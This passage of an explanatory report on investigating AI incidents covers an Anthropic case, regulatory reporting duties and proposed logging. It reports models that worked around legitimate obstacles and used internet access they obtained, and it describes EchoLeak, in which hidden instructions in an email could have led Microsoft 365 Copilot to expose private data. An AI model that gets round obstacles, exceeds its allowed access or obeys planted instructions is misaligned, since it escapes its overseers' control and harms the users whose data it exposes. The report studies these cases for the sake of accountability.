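Anthropic also looked for the origin of the behavior in training. It found no single root cause, but it did find that it had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these exercises scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The company now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the behavior.

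Outsiders emphasized different parts of this. The day after the July account, the security company Sophos published McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, which drew the same lessons he had drawn from an earlier incident at OpenAI. He had called that incident more a story about containment than about an attacker. After the September assessment, The Next Web wrote in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That is right about how the models got internet access, but it leaves out what they did with it. TechSpot reported that Anthropic admitted both an operational failure and imperfect alignment.

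The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a bad action alone does not establish misalignment, and that closer investigation of worrying behavior has mostly found harmless explanations. In this incident, however, closer investigation made the models look worse.

The company was investigating itself, so an independent finding would carry more weight. It agreed to give the research organization METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has argued independent investigators should also be able to run the models and search the training data. METR also wants them to assess whether the developer's planned repairs would address the root cause.

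### What incident rules ask about causes

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The usual deadline is 15 days after they learn of the incident. The link is between the harm and the system as a whole, so a provider that cannot tell whether its planner or its retrieval component failed must still report. The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so saving the system's state is partly a legal duty.

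Separate duties cover the most capable general-purpose models. A 2025 draft of the code of practice for these models, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, calls for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root cause analysis. The final code, published in July 2025, kept the root cause analysis. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* notes that the Act's article on serious incidents and the 2025 draft guidance explain what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to investigate.

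California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires less. A report of a critical safety incident must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer could supply all of this without knowing what caused the incident.

Ezell and colleagues propose more detailed records. They divide causes into system factors, such as training and prompts; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking a warning. These can all contribute to the same incident, so they are not rival suspects that could form a candidate set. To distinguish them, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep:

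- the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning
- the exact versions and settings, with a log of recent changes
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, with any errors

Reports would contain only the less sensitive parts, and investigators could request the rest. Full logs would expire after a default period unless an investigation began or the agent was doing high-risk work. The developer stores nothing under some customers' contracts, so it may be impossible to investigate their incidents thoroughly.

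Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have exposed private data through hidden instructions in an email. Public information showed that the software's defenses had missed the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for a user's request or recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. The model's written reasoning might help distinguish the two, although the Anthropic case shows that investigators should not rely on it alone.

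### Cause, blame and liability

A causal finding is about what would have happened if something had been different. Blame also depends on what people knew and could control, and liability on what a law or contract required of them. If a wrong document label caused the leak, the employee who entered it may still deserve no blame if they were following a faulty instruction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends assigning responsibility only where control exists.

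Some organizations separate these questions by holding a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for causes without assigning fault. Anthropic cited this practice in July when it wrote that many factors had contributed, but that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The company took on the work without implying that its actions were the only cause.

A component's share of past failures is an especially poor basis for liability. Suppose that different companies supply the planner and retrieval, and a court asks only which component more likely than not caused each of the 620 masked failures. If the planner's 90 percent share were enough to decide each case, its supplier would lose all 620, including the 60 that retrieval caused. Legal scholars call this the problem of naked statistical evidence. Saved queries could separate those 60 cases from the others,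 but Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage organizations from documenting incidents fully.
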